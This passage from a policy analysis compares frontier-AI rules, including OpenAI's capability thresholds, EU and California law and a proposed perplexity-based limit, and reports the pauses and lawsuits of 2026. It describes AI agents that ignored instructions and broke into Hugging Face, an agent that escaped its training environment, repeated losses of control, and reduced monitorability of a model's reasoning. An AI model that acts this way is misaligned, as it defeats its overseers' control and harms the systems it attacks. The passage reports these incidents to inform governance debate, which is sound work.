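| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic relevant training create known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack from one broad instruction |
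| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels that roughly match the distinction between risks that differ in degree and risks that differ in kind. In the framework, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI thus accepts that AI can bring new kinds of risk but ties them to particular abilities, so a model could reach Critical in biology while remaining poor at everything else.

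OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a cyber threshold and also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its framework.

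### A genome model and a coding agent

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, belongs to the family of models that researchers used to design bacteriophages. It has about 40 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each unit of data:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

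That is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about 2% of California's. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-6 Astra. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so Astra is almost certainly above the EU threshold and very probably above California's.

| Rule | Evo 2 | A coding agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk uses | Not covered: designing genomes is not a listed use, and the Act exempts models made solely for research | Covered only in a listed use, such as ranking job applicants |
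| EU duties for systemic risk | Not covered: too specialised and too small | Covered |
| California's frontier law | Not covered, for the same reasons | Covered, including some duties about internal use |
| OpenAI's framework | Could match the Critical wording if it helped an expert create a new threat, but the framework binds only OpenAI | Covered: rated Critical for cybersecurity |

None of these rules covers the genome model Evo 2. Any danger it poses would come from its one ability, and the only rule based on that ability doesn't apply to its developers. As a precaution, they voluntarily left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

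President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered this gap by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for models in general. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The rules are more likely to cover the coding agent, but they may measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face also ignored instructions. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as "Research Categories", but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. It does require a report on protection against misalignment once a model with long-range autonomy reaches High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas.

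### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should agree on limits tied partly to perplexity and should not cross a limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

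A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. The same number determines how far the model could compress the text, because a well-predicted token takes little space to record. Pachocki therefore treats training a better predictor and training a better compressor as the same thing.

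OpenAI published log-perplexities. The other two columns convert them, on the usual assumption of natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
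| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki thinks perplexity tracks general intelligence because, as it has fallen, models have gained new abilities that no one designed individually. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason productively in writing, an ability OpenAI then trained further to build its reasoning models. In his view, the initial training on text (pretraining) creates the abilities, and later training mostly brings them out. OpenAI has followed perplexity for years, whereas benchmarks become less useful as models master them.

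This gives perplexity one clear advantage over capability thresholds, which cover only the dangers that somebody has listed. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. AI recently made rapid progress on open problems in mathematics, and he fears that it could improve pretraining just as rapidly as soon as 2027 and that safety research would not keep up.

The evidence for a link between perplexity and abilities is weaker than it appears in the table. It comes from one company's models, whose later training changed along with their pretraining, and it shows only that perplexity and abilities changed together. OpenAI took the measurements on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

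### Objections to perplexity

Companies' scores are not directly comparable, because each company uses its own test data and its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,200 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.75. Judged by these scores, the first would look like GPT-4 and the second like the model that made the mathematical discoveries.

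Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting is not hard. Companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that labs' scores are not comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

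A more serious objection is that perplexity misses much of the progress that matters. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated these models as nearly the same.

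Some text is also impossible to predict, so log-perplexity has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. If the minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the remaining avoidable error, but an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. Evenly spaced limits on log-perplexity would therefore allow each step to remove a larger share of the remaining avoidable error than the last.

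Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, adds that a developer could deliberately raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models, because a limit on finished models lets a company keep improving its training methods. Others support perplexity limits. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric to set limits around.

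In a policy post on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They would loosen these limits as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This argument goes further than the usual one about misalignment, and it applies more to superintelligence than to AGI.

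*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post does suggest that this limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A strict version of that test might have stopped OpenAI's Astra, whose system card reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor its reasoning.

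### Astra's rating and the pauses of 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and two days later began releasing a version of the model that refuses advanced hacking requests.

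The rating changed what OpenAI did, so the threshold had a practical effect. But OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning, though the phrase "halt further development" might have led readers to expect a longer pause.

The Hugging Face attack, the incident that caused the most alarm, did not involve a model with that rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High for cybersecurity, and Astra took no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. In July, it had taken about a week to notice the attack. It now wants new monitors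 to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a likely serious breach is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they check.

Altman later conceded that the industry's frameworks had focused more on releasing finished models than on developing them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. After another agent escaped its training environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and now trains frontier models without live internet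 access. The delays were short, as OpenAI had released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November.

Anthropic's earlier policies included a pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Yet in August it halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Incidents seem to explain the pauses at both companies better than written commitments do, though Astra's rating also contributed to OpenAI's.

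The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. The companies also promised under the accord to develop shared safety standards. Altman thinks perplexity could help them do this, but a shared measure would not by itself make anyone obey a limit.

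### The November lawsuits

On 12 November, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups want to block the companies from developing further models and cite executives' own warnings of catastrophe. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also allege a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

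California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits, also for unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is a claim specific to AI. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of misleading the public about safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

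California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total, though the state may count violations differently. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

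The two California cases are based on the same laws but on different accounts of the danger. The nonprofits argue that frontier models threaten humanity and that no company can reliably control them. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

### Which rules suit which view

People who expect new kinds of risk from AGI have the most reason to want rules based on a model's generality and scale, and shared limits on development. They fear dangers that nobody has identified yet, and they think a model may do harm before it is released. In their view, a rule that applies only once a hospital or bank uses AI would come too late. Those who expect competition to make companies break their promises would not be satisfied with voluntary limits.

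Kapoor and Narayanan's argument fits rules about how AI is used, because a hospital's software and a company's payments agent need different controls. California's frontier law also includes some of the transparency measures they support. A cap on perplexity would fit their argument poorly because it limits capability, while they think the danger depends on the power people give a system. It would also be hard to enforce against the makers of freely available models.

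Critics who emphasise present harms would also start with the AI Act's high-risk list, since it covers welfare and credit decisions whether or not AGI arrives. The list's postponement is the kind of outcome they complain about. Bonta's suit also fits their view, because he blames a company for the attack.

For people who worry about a single dangerous ability, thresholds like OpenAI's address the right concern but apply to too few developers. A law could extend these thresholds to any laboratory that builds a powerful biological model, or restore a lower computing threshold for such models. It could also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.
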